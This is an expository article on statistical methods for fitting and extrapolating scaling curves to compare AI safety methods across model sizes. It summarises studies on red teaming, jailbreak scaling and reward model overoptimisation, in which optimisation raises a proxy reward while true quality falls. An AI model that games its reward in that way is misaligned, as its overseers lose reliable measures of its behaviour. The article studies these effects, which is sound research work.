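# Fitting and extrapolating scaling curves to compare AI safety methods

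## What a comparison along scaling curves asks

AI safety methods aim to reduce harmful behaviour by changing how developers train or run a language model. Some filter dangerous material out of the training text, some train the model to refuse certain requests, and some put instructions in front of every conversation. To compare two methods, researchers apply each to otherwise identical models and measure the violation rate, the share of test cases in which a model does what the method should prevent. Scaling curves extend this comparison across model sizes. Each curve plots an outcome, such as the violation rate, against the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) or against training compute, for one method applied at every size. The curves for two methods may run parallel, spread apart or meet.

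Researchers need the curves because they develop most methods on models much smaller than the ones they hope to protect. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, ran all their experiments on a single graphics card, mostly used models of about 8 billion parameters, and left larger ones to future work for lack of compute. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, so they tested their method by removing medical knowledge as a stand-in.

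A safety method's result at one model size may not carry over to another. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a safety method, applied between pretraining and fine-tuning, on three models of the Nemotron 3 family. The method was ineffective at 30 billion parameters and effective at 120 billion. At 550 billion, it reduced misaligned behaviour on unfamiliar test cases but made no notable difference on familiar ones. The experimenters had tuned their setup only at 120 billion, which may explain much of the pattern. Even so, a team that could test only one of these models would have reached a different conclusion depending on which one it tested.

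### A sketch with two methods

Suppose researchers train models of three sizes, once with method A and once with method B, and get the violation rates below. The numbers are invented, and the last row continues the pattern to a size nobody tested.

| Parameters | Method A | Method B | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 20.0% | 30.0% | −10.0 points |
| 1 billion | 15.9% | 18.9% | −3.0 points |
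| 10 billion | 12.6% | 11.9% | +0.7 points |
| 100 billion (untested) | 10.0% | 7.5% | +2.5 points |

Each method's results follow a power law, y = a·N^k, where y is the violation rate, N is the model size, a is a constant and k is the exponent. The exponent is −0.1 for method A, so each tenfold increase in size multiplies the violation rate by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79. For method B it is −0.2, so each tenfold increase multiplies the rate by about 0.63. When both axes are logarithmic, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent. B's line starts higher than A's and falls more steeply.

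The gap is the difference between the two methods at the same model size, measured here in percentage points. The crossover is the size at which the curves meet and the methods' order reverses. If n is the size in units of 100 million parameters, the curves meet where 0.20·n^−0.1 = 0.30·n^−0.2, so n^0.1 = 1.5 and n ≈ 58, or about 5.8 billion parameters.

Real measurements do not fall exactly on a line. Every training run involves random choices, and a number called the seed fixes them. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, for instance, the seed controls the starting values of the newly added weights and the order of the training examples. Changing only the seed shows how much results vary by chance. If a new seed typically moves a violation rate by one point, method B's 0.7-point lead at 10 billion parameters could be due to chance, and that lead is the only measured sign that the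 curves cross.

### Four claims of rising difficulty

The most modest claim is that method B does better at the sizes tested. Supporting it doesn't require a curve, but it does require the same test cases for both methods, equal care in tuning them, and enough seeds at each size to show that the difference exceeds chance. Kumar and colleagues trained every method with three seeds on three model families, at sizes of 8 or 9 billion parameters. They found that their method lowered the rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts by 13.6 percentage points on average, which is good evidence about models of that size.

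A claim that B's gap over A grows with size is a claim about the difference between two slopes. Supporting it requires several sizes, a stated scale for the gap, and a change in the gap larger than seeds alone would produce. A straight line always fits two sizes exactly, so there is no third point to test it against. *StepSafe* (2026) compares a safety-training method with the untrained model at 4 and 8 billion parameters and concludes that the gain persists. It does persist, but on the summary score it falls from 24.5 points at the smaller size to 18.5 at the larger. The reduction in attack success rate shrinks proportionally more, from 5.7 points to 1.0. Two sizes are not enough to tell whether the gains would keep shrinking in larger models.

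Rathi and Radford used a longer series of models, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, to compare removing whole medical documents from the training text with removing only the medical tokens (words or pieces of words). They calculated how many times more compute each filtered model used than an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. This ratio was higher for token filtering at every size, and it increased with model size for both methods. At the largest size it was more than 7,000 for token filtering and about 30 for document filtering. The increase means that filtered models have an exponent closer to zero on medical text, so they improve less with each tenfold increase in scale. Extending this result to knowledge of weapons relies on the analogy with medicine.

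To claim that B overtakes A, researchers need measurements that show A clearly ahead at smaller sizes and B clearly ahead at larger ones. Estimating the crossover size is harder, because a small error in a slope moves it a long way. If method B in the sketch had an exponent of −0.18 instead of −0.20, the curves would meet at about 16 billion parameters, and B would still be behind at every size tested.

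Reversals do occur, and the clearest cases come from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, where the outcome is the loss, a measure of prediction error. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examines how often to repeat a limited dataset. On text derived from Wikipedia, 36 repetitions gave a lower mean loss than 24 for a model of 35 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, named such reversals "scaling law crossover" and gave three examples. In one, a package of changes to architecture and training beat the baseline in small runs but did worse once training compute passed roughly 200 to 300 exaflops (an exaflop here is 10^18 arithmetic operations),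 and Xiao could not explain why.

In a similar case from alignment training, *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) compares methods that train a model on people's preferences between answers. RPO and RIPO led at 135 million parameters, with RDPO behind them. The three were comparable at 360 million, and RDPO was clearly best at 1.7 billion. The paper measured how often one model's answers beat another's, so the reversal concerns preference training in general, not violation rates.

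The hardest claim to support is that B will be better at a size nobody tested. It needs a fitted curve, evidence that the curve predicts sizes left out of the fit, and a reason to expect that nothing important changes at larger sizes. It is easy to make this claim unintentionally. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tests a method that adds reflections on safety to the pretraining text, using models of 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The method had the lowest attack success rate at all four sizes, and the paper takes this to suggest that the benefits "persist at larger scales". The measurements support that conclusion if "larger" means 4 billion parameters. For a model a hundred times that size, the results are encouraging but not enough for a forecast, and another result from the same experiment gives some reason for caution. On a separate test of recognising unsafe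 text, the rival method, which adds safety only after pretraining, was worse at every size but improved rapidly as models grew.

These claims do not imply one another. In the sketch, a researcher who stopped at 1 billion parameters would correctly report both that B is worse at every tested size and that B is catching up. Whether to use B on a model of 100 billion parameters depends on which observation still holds at that size.

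### Two early comparisons

Alignment researchers borrowed the scaling curve from pretraining, where the loss falls as a power law in parameters, data and compute, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude (Canale, 2026, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*). Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) applied it to alignment training in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They used seven models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times larger than the last and all pretrained on 400 billion tokens. This range of 3.6 orders of magnitude is wide even by today's standards.

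Askell and colleagues asked which training objective improves fastest with model size. In imitation learning, a model learns to reproduce examples of good behaviour. In preference modelling, it sees a good and a bad example together and learns to give each a score r. The loss for a pair is log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)), which approaches zero as the good example's score rises above the bad one's. They divided preference modelling tasks into those with ranked data, where examples lie on a scale of quality, as summaries do, and those with binary data, where there are only two labels, as when code passes or fails its tests.

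In their main comparison, Askell and colleagues plot the accuracy of preference modelling minus that of imitation learning against model size. Preference modelling did much better on the three ranked datasets, and its lead often grew with size. On the six binary datasets there was little difference at any size. The evidence that preference modelling leads is therefore stronger than the evidence that its lead grows, and Askell and colleagues worded their conclusion to reflect this and called for further work.

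The same paper contains an early crossover. Askell and colleagues put fourteen invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant before the model's input and checked whether this prompt damaged other abilities. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the models of 13 and 52 billion parameters better. The crossover depended on the test as well as the prompt, because when the models had to predict the last word of a passage, the prompt did slight damage that hardly varied with model size.

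One of their curves also shows how human raters can distort a trend. Contractors compared the models' answers in pairs, and the resulting preference scores rose linearly with the logarithm of model size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed between 13 and 52 billion. Askell and colleagues did not believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They attributed the flat stretch to raters having little instruction and an incentive to finish quickly.

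Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, turned to resistance against attack. In red teaming, people deliberately try to provoke harmful output. A team of 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 such attempts on four kinds of model, each at 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt;
- a model with the fourteen-conversation prompt;
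- a model with rejection sampling, which generates sixteen answers and keeps the two that a separate scoring model rates least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model itself to earn high ratings from that scoring model.

Each of the twelve combinations received between 1,151 and 17,739 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues reported that larger RLHF models were harder to red-team, while the other three kinds showed a flat trend with size.

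That result depends on which outcome goes on the vertical axis. The trend appears in the harmlessness score, which comes from the scoring model. The attackers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model. The ratings are noisy, since reviewers who reread a sample of the conversations agreed only modestly on which attacks had worked. The harmlessness score is smoother, but it favors RLHF, which trains a model to raise that score. The scoring model also grew along with the model it trained, so part of the trend may come from a better scoring model.

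In the workers' ratings, rejection sampling was the hardest to attack at every model size, though Ganguli and colleagues thought this might be because its answers tended to be evasive. On the harmlessness score, RLHF drew level with it at 52 billion parameters. Extending the two lines would predict a crossover just beyond the largest model, but that prediction would rest on three sizes spanning about a 20-fold range. The experiment supports the claim that RLHF caught up on this score, but RLHF was not ahead at any size tested.

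The prompt also did not help against live attackers. Askell and colleagues had earlier found that it reduced toxic text, and that it did so more in larger models when the input was toxic. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that the fixed test inputs in the earlier study were less adversarial than a person in conversation. A method's advantage can therefore grow with model size on one evaluation and be absent on another.

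### How thin the evidence still is

Canale's single-author preprint collects published findings on how safety changes with model size and sorts them into seven categories, from jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safety training) to the loss of capability that safety training can cause. Most comparisons cover two to five sizes within one model family. In five categories, some findings suggest improvement with size and others suggest deterioration. For example, jailbreaks built from many sample dialogues need fewer of them to succeed against larger models, but larger models also learn more from each example in adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against it. Sometimes the findings conflict within one family. Between the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, one kind of error fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while sycophancy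 about images (a tendency to agree with the user) rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

Much of this evidence bears only indirectly on the choice between methods. Many entries track one risk across model sizes, which gives a single curve. Showing even that the gap between two methods grows requires two curves from the same models and tests. The Ganguli study is among the few entries that compare several methods, but it covers only three model sizes. Pooling studies to get longer curves would not easily solve the problem because, as Canale points out, papers define the level of safety differently, many stop at 70 billion parameters, and some mix models from different families.

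## Choosing the curve and the scale on which the gap is measured

In the sketch above, methods A and B follow exact power laws because the numbers are invented. With real measurements, researchers have to choose which formula to fit. They also have to choose how to express the gap between two methods, since the same gap can shrink in percentage points while growing as a ratio. Either choice can change whether one method appears to gain on the other.

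Pretraining researchers usually choose a power law. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that 45 used one, while only 28 described how they fitted the curve. These papers usually model a loss, which has no upper limit. A violation rate must stay between 0 and 1, so a curve that fits losses well may fit violation rates poorly.

### Candidate curves

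In these formulas, N is the model size, y is the outcome and p is a rate between 0 and 1. The other letters, except the mathematical constant e, are constants that researchers estimate from the measurements.

| Curve | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | y = a·N^k | straight line on logarithmic axes |
| Power law with a floor | y = c + a·N^k, with k below 0 | falls and levels off at c |
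| Exponential | y = a·e^(−N/s) | falls by the same factor for every fixed number of added parameters |
| Logistic | ln(p/(1−p)) = α + β·log₁₀N | S-shaped, always between 0 and 1 |
| Broken power law with one break | y = c + a·N^k·(1 + (N/d)^(1/f))^(h·f) | exponent changes from k to k + h around size d |

A pure power law suits a violation rate that stays well below one half and falls by about the same proportion with each tenfold increase in size. The curve falls towards zero, so using it means assuming that enough scale would remove nearly every violation.

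Adding a floor to the curve relaxes that assumption. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, the measured violation rate will level off near 1% however good the model becomes. Floors are also common in scaling curves for pretraining. One formula that Li and colleagues discuss gives the loss as L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens and the floor E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

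Leaving out a floor can create a false difference between two slopes. Suppose each method's violation rate is 16%·n^−0.3 plus a floor, where n is the model size in units of 100 million parameters. With a floor of 1%, the rates at n = 1, 10 and 100 are 17.0%, 9.0% and 5.0%. With a floor of 4%, they are 20.0%, 12.0% and 8.0%. Pure power laws fitted to these rates have exponents of about −0.26 and −0.20. Judging by the exponents alone, a researcher would conclude that the first method improves faster with scale, although the gap is 3 percentage points at every size.

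An exponential curve is rarely suitable when the horizontal axis is model size, because it falls too fast. An exponential through method A's first two points in the sketch gives 1.6% at 10 billion parameters, where the power law gives 12.6%. Exponentials fit better when the horizontal axis is the number of attack attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, the share of models still unbroken falls by a constant factor with each attempt. Canale cites a preprint in which attack success follows either a polynomial or an exponential law, and points out that such laws describe the attacker's effort, not model size.

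The logistic curve is a sensible default for a violation rate. It makes the odds, p/(1−p), follow a power law in model size. At low rates, the odds nearly equal the rate (at 2% the odds are 0.0204), so the logistic curve is almost the same as a power law for the rate itself. The two curves differ more as the rate approaches one half.

Each of these curves either only rises or only falls. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed the broken power law for trends that change direction or speed, and reported that it extrapolated better than simpler curves on most of the tasks compared. The constant f sets how sharp the break is. Even with a single break, the formula has six constants, and most safety comparisons include fewer than six model sizes.

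There is reason to expect bends in safety scaling curves, because a total violation rate often adds up several kinds of violation. Canale proved that a sum of power laws with different exponents is not a power law. Its slope on logarithmic axes rises with size, at a rate equal to the variance of the exponents, weighted by each kind's share of the total. Suppose one kind of violation follows 8%·n^−0.5 and another follows 2%·n^0.1. The total is 10.0%, 5.0% and 4.0% at n = 1, 10 and 100. A power law with a floor passes through all three points and predicts 3.7% at n = 1,000, but the true total there is 4.2% and rising.

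### Rates near 0% and 100%

A power law has no upper limit, so if a rate is already high and still growing, the curve will eventually predict values above 100%. In Canale's collection, sycophancy about images rose from 72.4% to 95.3% over roughly a tenfold increase in model size. A power law through those two points predicts about 125% for a model ten times larger still, while a straight line in log-odds predicts 99.4%. Two points are too few for a forecast, but they are enough to rule out a power law here.

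Binomial regression fits that straight line in log-odds directly to the counts. It treats the number of violations as the result of T independent test cases, each with probability p of a violation, and finds the constants that make the observed counts most likely. To compare two methods, researchers fit both at once:

ln(p/(1−p)) = α + β·x + γ·m + δ·m·x

Here x is log₁₀N, and m is 0 for method A and 1 for method B. The gap between the methods in log-odds is γ + δ·x, so δ is the change in the gap for each tenfold increase in model size, and the curves cross at x = −γ/δ.

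Working with counts also weights each point by its precision. In 1,000 test cases, a model with a true violation rate of 10% produces about 100 violations, with a standard deviation of 9.5, or 9.5% of the expected count. A model with a true rate of 1% produces about 10, with a standard deviation of 3.1, or 31% of the expected count. An ordinary least-squares fit to the logarithms of the rates gives both points equal weight, while binomial regression gives more weight to the first because its relative uncertainty is smaller.

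The binomial model still leaves out variation between training runs. All the test cases for one run use the same trained model, and another seed would produce a model with a somewhat different p. If researchers ignore this, thousands of test cases can make a single run look like strong evidence. Canale recommends either binomial or beta-binomial regression for counts. Beta-binomial regression lets p vary from run to run, which suits experiments with several seeds.

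### Zeros and targets that models never reach

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so a fit to log violation rates cannot include a model that commits no violations in, say, 500 test cases. Dropping this result, which is the method's best and often comes from the largest model, makes the method seem to improve more slowly than it does. Adding a small constant to every count keeps the point, but the fitted slope then depends on the constant.

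Binomial regression can use a count of zero violations directly, because the probability of no violations in T cases is (1−p)^T, where p is the true violation rate. With 500 cases and a true rate of 0.6%, that probability is about 5%, so observing no violations is compatible with true rates up to roughly 0.6%. But if a method produces no violations at any size, even binomial regression cannot estimate its slope.

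A similar problem arises when researchers fix a target, such as a violation rate of 10%, and measure how much safety training each model needs to reach it. Canale calls this amount the alignment burden. It is zero for a model that meets the target before training. If a model still misses the target when training ends, researchers know only that its burden exceeds the amount of training they used, so the value is right-censored.

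Models of 1 and 10 billion parameters might need 1,000 and 2,000 training examples to reach a target, while a model of 100 billion might still miss it after 4,000, when the budget runs out. Recording 4,000 for the largest model would produce a perfect power law with an exponent of 0.30, but the true exponent could be much higher.

Censored regression assumes that the logarithm of the burden B varies around a straight line, ln B = a + k·ln N, with a normal distribution of standard deviation σ. An exact measurement contributes the density of that distribution at the measured value to the likelihood. A right-censored measurement, known only to exceed the limit of 4,000, contributes the probability of exceeding it, 1 − Φ((ln 4,000 − a − k·ln N)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The Tobit model is the standard version for a known limit.

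Sometimes researchers know both a lower and an upper bound on the amount of training needed to reach a target. In adversarial-training data that Canale reanalysed, the experimenters had tested the models only every few rounds, so this amount lay somewhere between the last test above the target and the first test below it. Such an observation contributes to the likelihood the probability of falling inside that interval. Methods for censored data still need some models to reach the target, though. When the models had trained against a weaker attack than the one in the test, none of them got below 15% attack success against a target of 10%, so every observation was censored and Canale could not estimate an exponent.

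Lost capability can also be negative, because safety training sometimes improves a model's other abilities. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so Canale recommends modelling lost capability as a signed quantity, without taking logarithms.

### Choosing between curves with few points

A high R² is weak evidence that a fitted curve has the right shape. R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that the curve accounts for, and when the measurements fall steadily, almost any falling curve accounts for most of it. Method B's three rates in the sketch follow a power law exactly, but a straight line in percentage points against the logarithm of size still has an R² of 0.98. That line gives 2.2% at 100 billion parameters, where the power law gives 7.5%, and about −7% at 1 trillion.

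A harder test is to fit each candidate curve to all but the largest model size and compare the errors at that size. Caballero and colleagues ranked curves this way, with held-out points beyond the range of the fit. The test can expose a curve with too many constants, which can pass close to every fitted point and then miss badly outside them. With five model sizes, however, it leaves four points for the fit and one for the test, so seed noise at the largest size may determine which curve has the smallest error.

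Information criteria use all the points and charge a penalty for each constant. For a least-squares fit with M points and K constants, counting σ as one of them, the corrected Akaike criterion is

AICc = M·ln(RSS/M) + 2K + 2K(K+1)/(M−K−1)

where RSS is the sum of squared distances between the points and the curve. Lower values are better. A pure power law has K = 3, and a floor raises K to 4. With eight model sizes, the floor raises the penalty from 12 to 21.3, so it must cut RSS by a factor of about 3.2 to justify itself. With five sizes, the last term for the curve with a floor divides by zero, and the criterion cannot assess it at all. Researchers must also fit every candidate to the same outcome, because an AICc calculated on raw rates is not comparable with one calculated on their logarithms.

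Pretraining studies often have more data. In the survey by Li and colleagues, the papers that reported the number of points per fit used from 4 to several hundred, and most used fewer than 50. Safety comparisons tend to be at the low end of that range. With so few points, what researchers know about the outcome matters more for choosing a curve than how well each curve fits. For example, a bounded rate favours the logistic curve, and a known judge error favours a curve with a floor. If two curves fit about equally well and only one produces a crossover, the crossover depends on the choice of curve.

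### Percentage points, ratios and odds

Suppose a safety method always divides the odds of a violation by 1.5, and that larger models commit fewer violations even without the method. At a starting rate of 50%, the odds are 1. The method reduces them to 0.667, a rate of 40%.

| Rate without the method | Rate with the method | Cut in percentage points | Relative cut | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
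| 50% | 40% | 10 | 20% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 3.1 | 31% | 1.5 |
| 2% | 1.3% | 0.7 | 33% | 1.5 |

As models get larger, the benefit shrinks in percentage points, grows in relative terms and stays constant in odds. All three descriptions are correct, so the claim that a method "works better on larger models" is incomplete without the scale on which the benefit is measured.

The right scale depends on the use. Percentage points suit a developer who wants to know how many harmful answers a method will prevent. Over a million harmful requests, a cut from 50% to 40% prevents 100,000 harmful answers, while a cut from 2% to 1.34% prevents about 6,600. Relative cuts show how much of the remaining harm the method removes. Odds help separate a change in the method's strength from a change in the starting rate. For example, attack success fell less for the larger *StepSafe* model, and the cut in points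 alone does not show whether the method had weakened or the larger model had fewer failures left to remove.

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested 18 open models with 3 to 671 billion parameters on robot planning. They fitted straight lines to the results in percentage points against the logarithm of model size. With each tenfold increase in model size, the share of tasks with a workable plan rose by 26.8 points, and the share with a plan that was both workable and safe rose by 12.0 points, or 0.45 times as fast.

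Zhang and colleagues also found that the share of safe, workable plans was close to the share of workable plans multiplied by the danger avoidance rate, which is how often a model avoids danger whether or not its plan works. If danger avoidance stayed at 50% while the share of workable plans rose from 20% to 40%, the share of safe, workable plans would rise from 10% to 20%. The second share would gain half as many percentage points, but both would double, so their slopes would be equal on a logarithmic scale. The ratio of 0.45 therefore depends on measuring the shares in percentage points.

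The finding that danger avoidance improves slowly holds up better. Between Llama models of 3 and 405 billion parameters, danger avoidance rose from 41.4% to 52.0%, while workable plans rose from 0.5% to 52.5%. The gain in danger avoidance was about a fifth of the gain in workable plans in percentage points, and less than a tenth in log-odds.

### Gaps that a change of scale can remove

Statisticians call a gap that changes with model size an interaction, because the method's effect depends on size. Psychologists have studied the same problem in memory experiments. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which people recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two conditions. The share of correct answers falls further in one condition, and a researcher concludes that people forget faster there.

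Loftus objected that the theory concerns the quality of the stored information, and that the share of correct answers need not rise in proportion to that quality. He drew four possible curves linking quality to correct answers and applied each to the same data. With two of the curves, forgetting was faster in that condition. With another it was equally fast in both conditions, and with the last it was slower.

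*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls interactions that depend on the measurement scale in this way "removable". For example, the gap for the method that divides the odds by 1.5 shrinks from 10 points to 0.7, but it stays constant when measured in log-odds. Transforming the scale can also create an interaction where there was none, as *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* points out for memory scores.

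Taking logarithms or log-odds cannot remove a crossover, because these transformations preserve the order of any two values. If method B has the higher violation rate at 1 billion parameters and the lower one at 10 billion, the same is true of its log-odds. The curves also meet at the same model size on both scales, because equal rates have equal log-odds.

Loftus's definition of a crossover includes some cases where the curves never meet. Suppose method A's violation rate rises from 20% to 25% as models grow, while method B's falls from 15% to 10%. Method B is better at both sizes, but the gap grows on every monotone rescaling of the violation rate, because no such rescaling can make the two curves move in the same direction. When both rates fall and the curves stay apart, some monotone rescaling can remove the growth in the gap, so a researcher who reports a growing gap needs a reason for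 preferring the scale on which it grows.

This protection covers only changes to the aggregate score. Changing each answer's score before averaging can still move a crossover. For example, a judge might rate the harm in each answer from 0 to 1. With method A, every answer scores 0.3 at every model size. Method B's answers score either 0 or 1, with 40% scoring 1 for the small model, 20% for the medium one and 5% for the large one. Method B's average therefore drops below method A's between the small and medium models.

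Suppose the researchers decide that severe answers deserve more weight and square each score before averaging. Method A's average becomes 0.09 at every size, while method B's averages stay at 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, because squaring does not change 0 or 1. The crossover moves to between the medium and large models. Squaring the averages instead would not have moved it. Counting an answer as a violation only if its score is above some threshold also changes individual scores before averaging, so it can move a crossover too.

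### Reward models and optimisation distance

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) developed their own formulas for an early safety question, which was how to predict when RLHF goes too far. Past that point, the score from the reward model (the scoring model used in training) keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, who would have cost too much. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, then used the labels to train and check smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score of its outputs.

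They optimised in two ways: by reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, a form of rejection sampling that keeps only the answer with the highest proxy score out of n. The horizontal axis is d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n. The gold score R followed

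- best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·ln d)

with separate values of α and β for each method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

Model size affects the curve through its coefficients, which changed smoothly as the proxy reward models grew, roughly in line with the logarithm of their size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same at all sizes and let β account for the differences. Because β falls with size, optimisation can go further against a larger reward model before the gold score drops. Gao and colleagues left out two even smaller reward models, which had performed near chance and off the trend.

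"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used held-out testing when choosing its formulas. For reinforcement learning, the researchers also tried d·(α − β·ln(1+d)), which behaves better near zero, where their chosen formula has an infinite slope. They rejected this alternative because it extrapolated substantially worse. A version with a power of d in place of the logarithm needed an extra constant, and its best fits closely resembled the logarithm anyway. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats. Only then did they run the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well. This is stronger evidence than a fit to data they had already seen.

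The comparison between reinforcement learning and best-of-n depends on the horizontal axis. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence, so when the gold score is plotted against KL divergence, it seems slower both to improve the score and to damage it. When the gold score is plotted against the proxy score, the methods look much more alike, and reinforcement learning reaches a higher peak. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare amounts of optimisation between methods. The same caution applies to model size, because if one safety method uses more compute than another at the same number of parameters, their curves may cross at one place when plotted against parameters and at another when plotted against compute.

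Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tried the reinforcement-learning formula on methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They used three such methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise text. They replaced the gold score with the share of the model's summaries that GPT-4 preferred to those in the dataset.

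The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well. The result therefore supports using d as the horizontal axis more than including the logarithm in the formula. A win rate must also stay between 0 and 1, while the formula falls without limit as d grows, so it can describe only the middle of the range.

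In these experiments, the 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately with all three methods. The largest model was less prone to it and, with IPO, showed little or none. Gao and colleagues had found that size made almost no difference when they compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters optimised against the same reward model. The two results are compatible. Direct preference training builds the reward model implicitly into the language model, so Rafailov and colleagues were changing the size of both at once.

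## What three to eight model sizes can show

After choosing a curve and a scale, researchers need to know how precisely a few model sizes can determine the slope. If the curve is a power law and the sizes are evenly spaced, they can calculate this with a short formula before training any models.

### The uncertainty of a fitted exponent

In logarithms, the power law is ln y = ln a + k·x, where x is ln N. Least squares estimates its slope as

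k̂ = Σ(x − x̄)·ln y / Sxx, with Sxx = Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the x values. Suppose each measured ln y misses the true line by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ, the residual spread. The estimated slope is a weighted sum of the ln y values, and adding up their variances gives it a standard error of σ/√Sxx.

If m sizes are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale over R decades, neighbouring values of x are R·ln 10/(m−1) apart, and the sum becomes

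Sxx = (R·ln 10)²·m(m+1)/(12(m−1))

Researchers usually have to estimate σ from the same m points. Fitting the line uses up two degrees of freedom, so m−2 remain for estimating the noise. The 95% interval for the exponent then extends on each side of the estimate by a half-width of

t(m−2)·σ/√Sxx

where t(m−2) comes from Student's t distribution. This multiplier is close to 2 when there are many points and much larger when there are few.

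| Sizes | t(m−2) | Half-width over 1 decade | Over 2 decades | Over 3 decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 7.8σ | 3.9σ | 2.6σ |
| 4 | 4.30 | 2.5σ | 1.3σ | 0.84σ |
| 5 | 3.18 | 1.7σ | 0.87σ | 0.58σ |
| 6 | 2.78 | 1.4σ | 0.72σ | 0.48σ |
| 7 | 2.57 | 1.3σ | 0.63σ | 0.42σ |
| 8 | 2.45 | 1.1σ | 0.57σ | 0.38σ |

A σ of 0.1 means that the measurements typically lie about 10% above or below the line. With five sizes over two decades, the half-width is 0.087. An estimated exponent of −0.1, like method A's in the sketch, would have an interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, which is just enough to show that the violation rate falls as size increases. With three sizes over one decade, the half-width is 0.78. With the same estimate, the violation rate could do anything from falling by 87% to nearly quintupling with each tenfold increase in size.

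Canale uses this formula to plan measurements, starting from a target half-width of 0.1. Five model sizes spanning a 100-fold range meet that target only if σ is at most 0.11. Seven sizes over the same range meet it if σ is at most 0.16.

Going from three sizes to four within one decade cuts the half-width by two thirds. Almost all of the improvement comes from the smaller t multiplier, because √Sxx rises only from 1.63 to 1.72. With three evenly spaced sizes, the only evidence about noise is how far the middle point lies from the line joining the outer two. That distance can be small by chance. In about 8% of experiments, the estimated σ would be less than a tenth of the true one, which is why the multiplier is as large as 12.7. Three points that lie almost exactly on a line are therefore weak evidence that the noise is low.

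Adding a floor to the curve uses another degree of freedom, so four sizes with a floor have the same multiplier as three without one. The floor also makes the exponent harder to estimate because, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out, the uncertainties in the two are coupled. In the earlier example with violation rates of 17%, 9% and 5%, the floor is 1% and the exponent is −0.30. If the middle rate is 8.5%, the floor rises to 2.6% and the exponent becomes −0.39. If it is 9.5%, the exponent is −0.22 and the floor is negative, which is impossible for a rate. A pure power law gives the same exponent in all three cases, because with three evenly spaced sizes the exponent depends only on the outer points.

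Some researchers avoid this instability by fixing the floor in advance. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026), a pretraining study, sets the loss floor at 1.55 for every group of models and reports that a different value mainly rescales the main exponent. Exponents fitted with different assumed floors are therefore not comparable.

The t multiplier also applies to curves with more constants, where each constant uses up one degree of freedom. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) compares two types of image-and-text model along their scaling curves and uses the t multiplier for the intervals around predicted performance.

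### Why the range matters more than the number of sizes

The half-width is inversely proportional to R, so doubling the range in decades halves it. Adding sizes within the same range helps much less. Five sizes over two decades give a half-width of 0.87σ, and matching that within a single decade would take 13 sizes. If σ were already known, extra sizes would no longer help by improving its estimate, and matching five sizes over two decades would take about 28 within one.

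Adding small models takes the least compute of any way to widen the range, but it can distort the slope. Canale points out that a base model of 70 million parameters cannot be meaningfully sycophantic, and recommends leaving out models that lack basic competence at the task. The formula also assumes one straight line over the whole range. If the curve bends, a wider range gives a precise estimate of an average slope that may not apply at either end.

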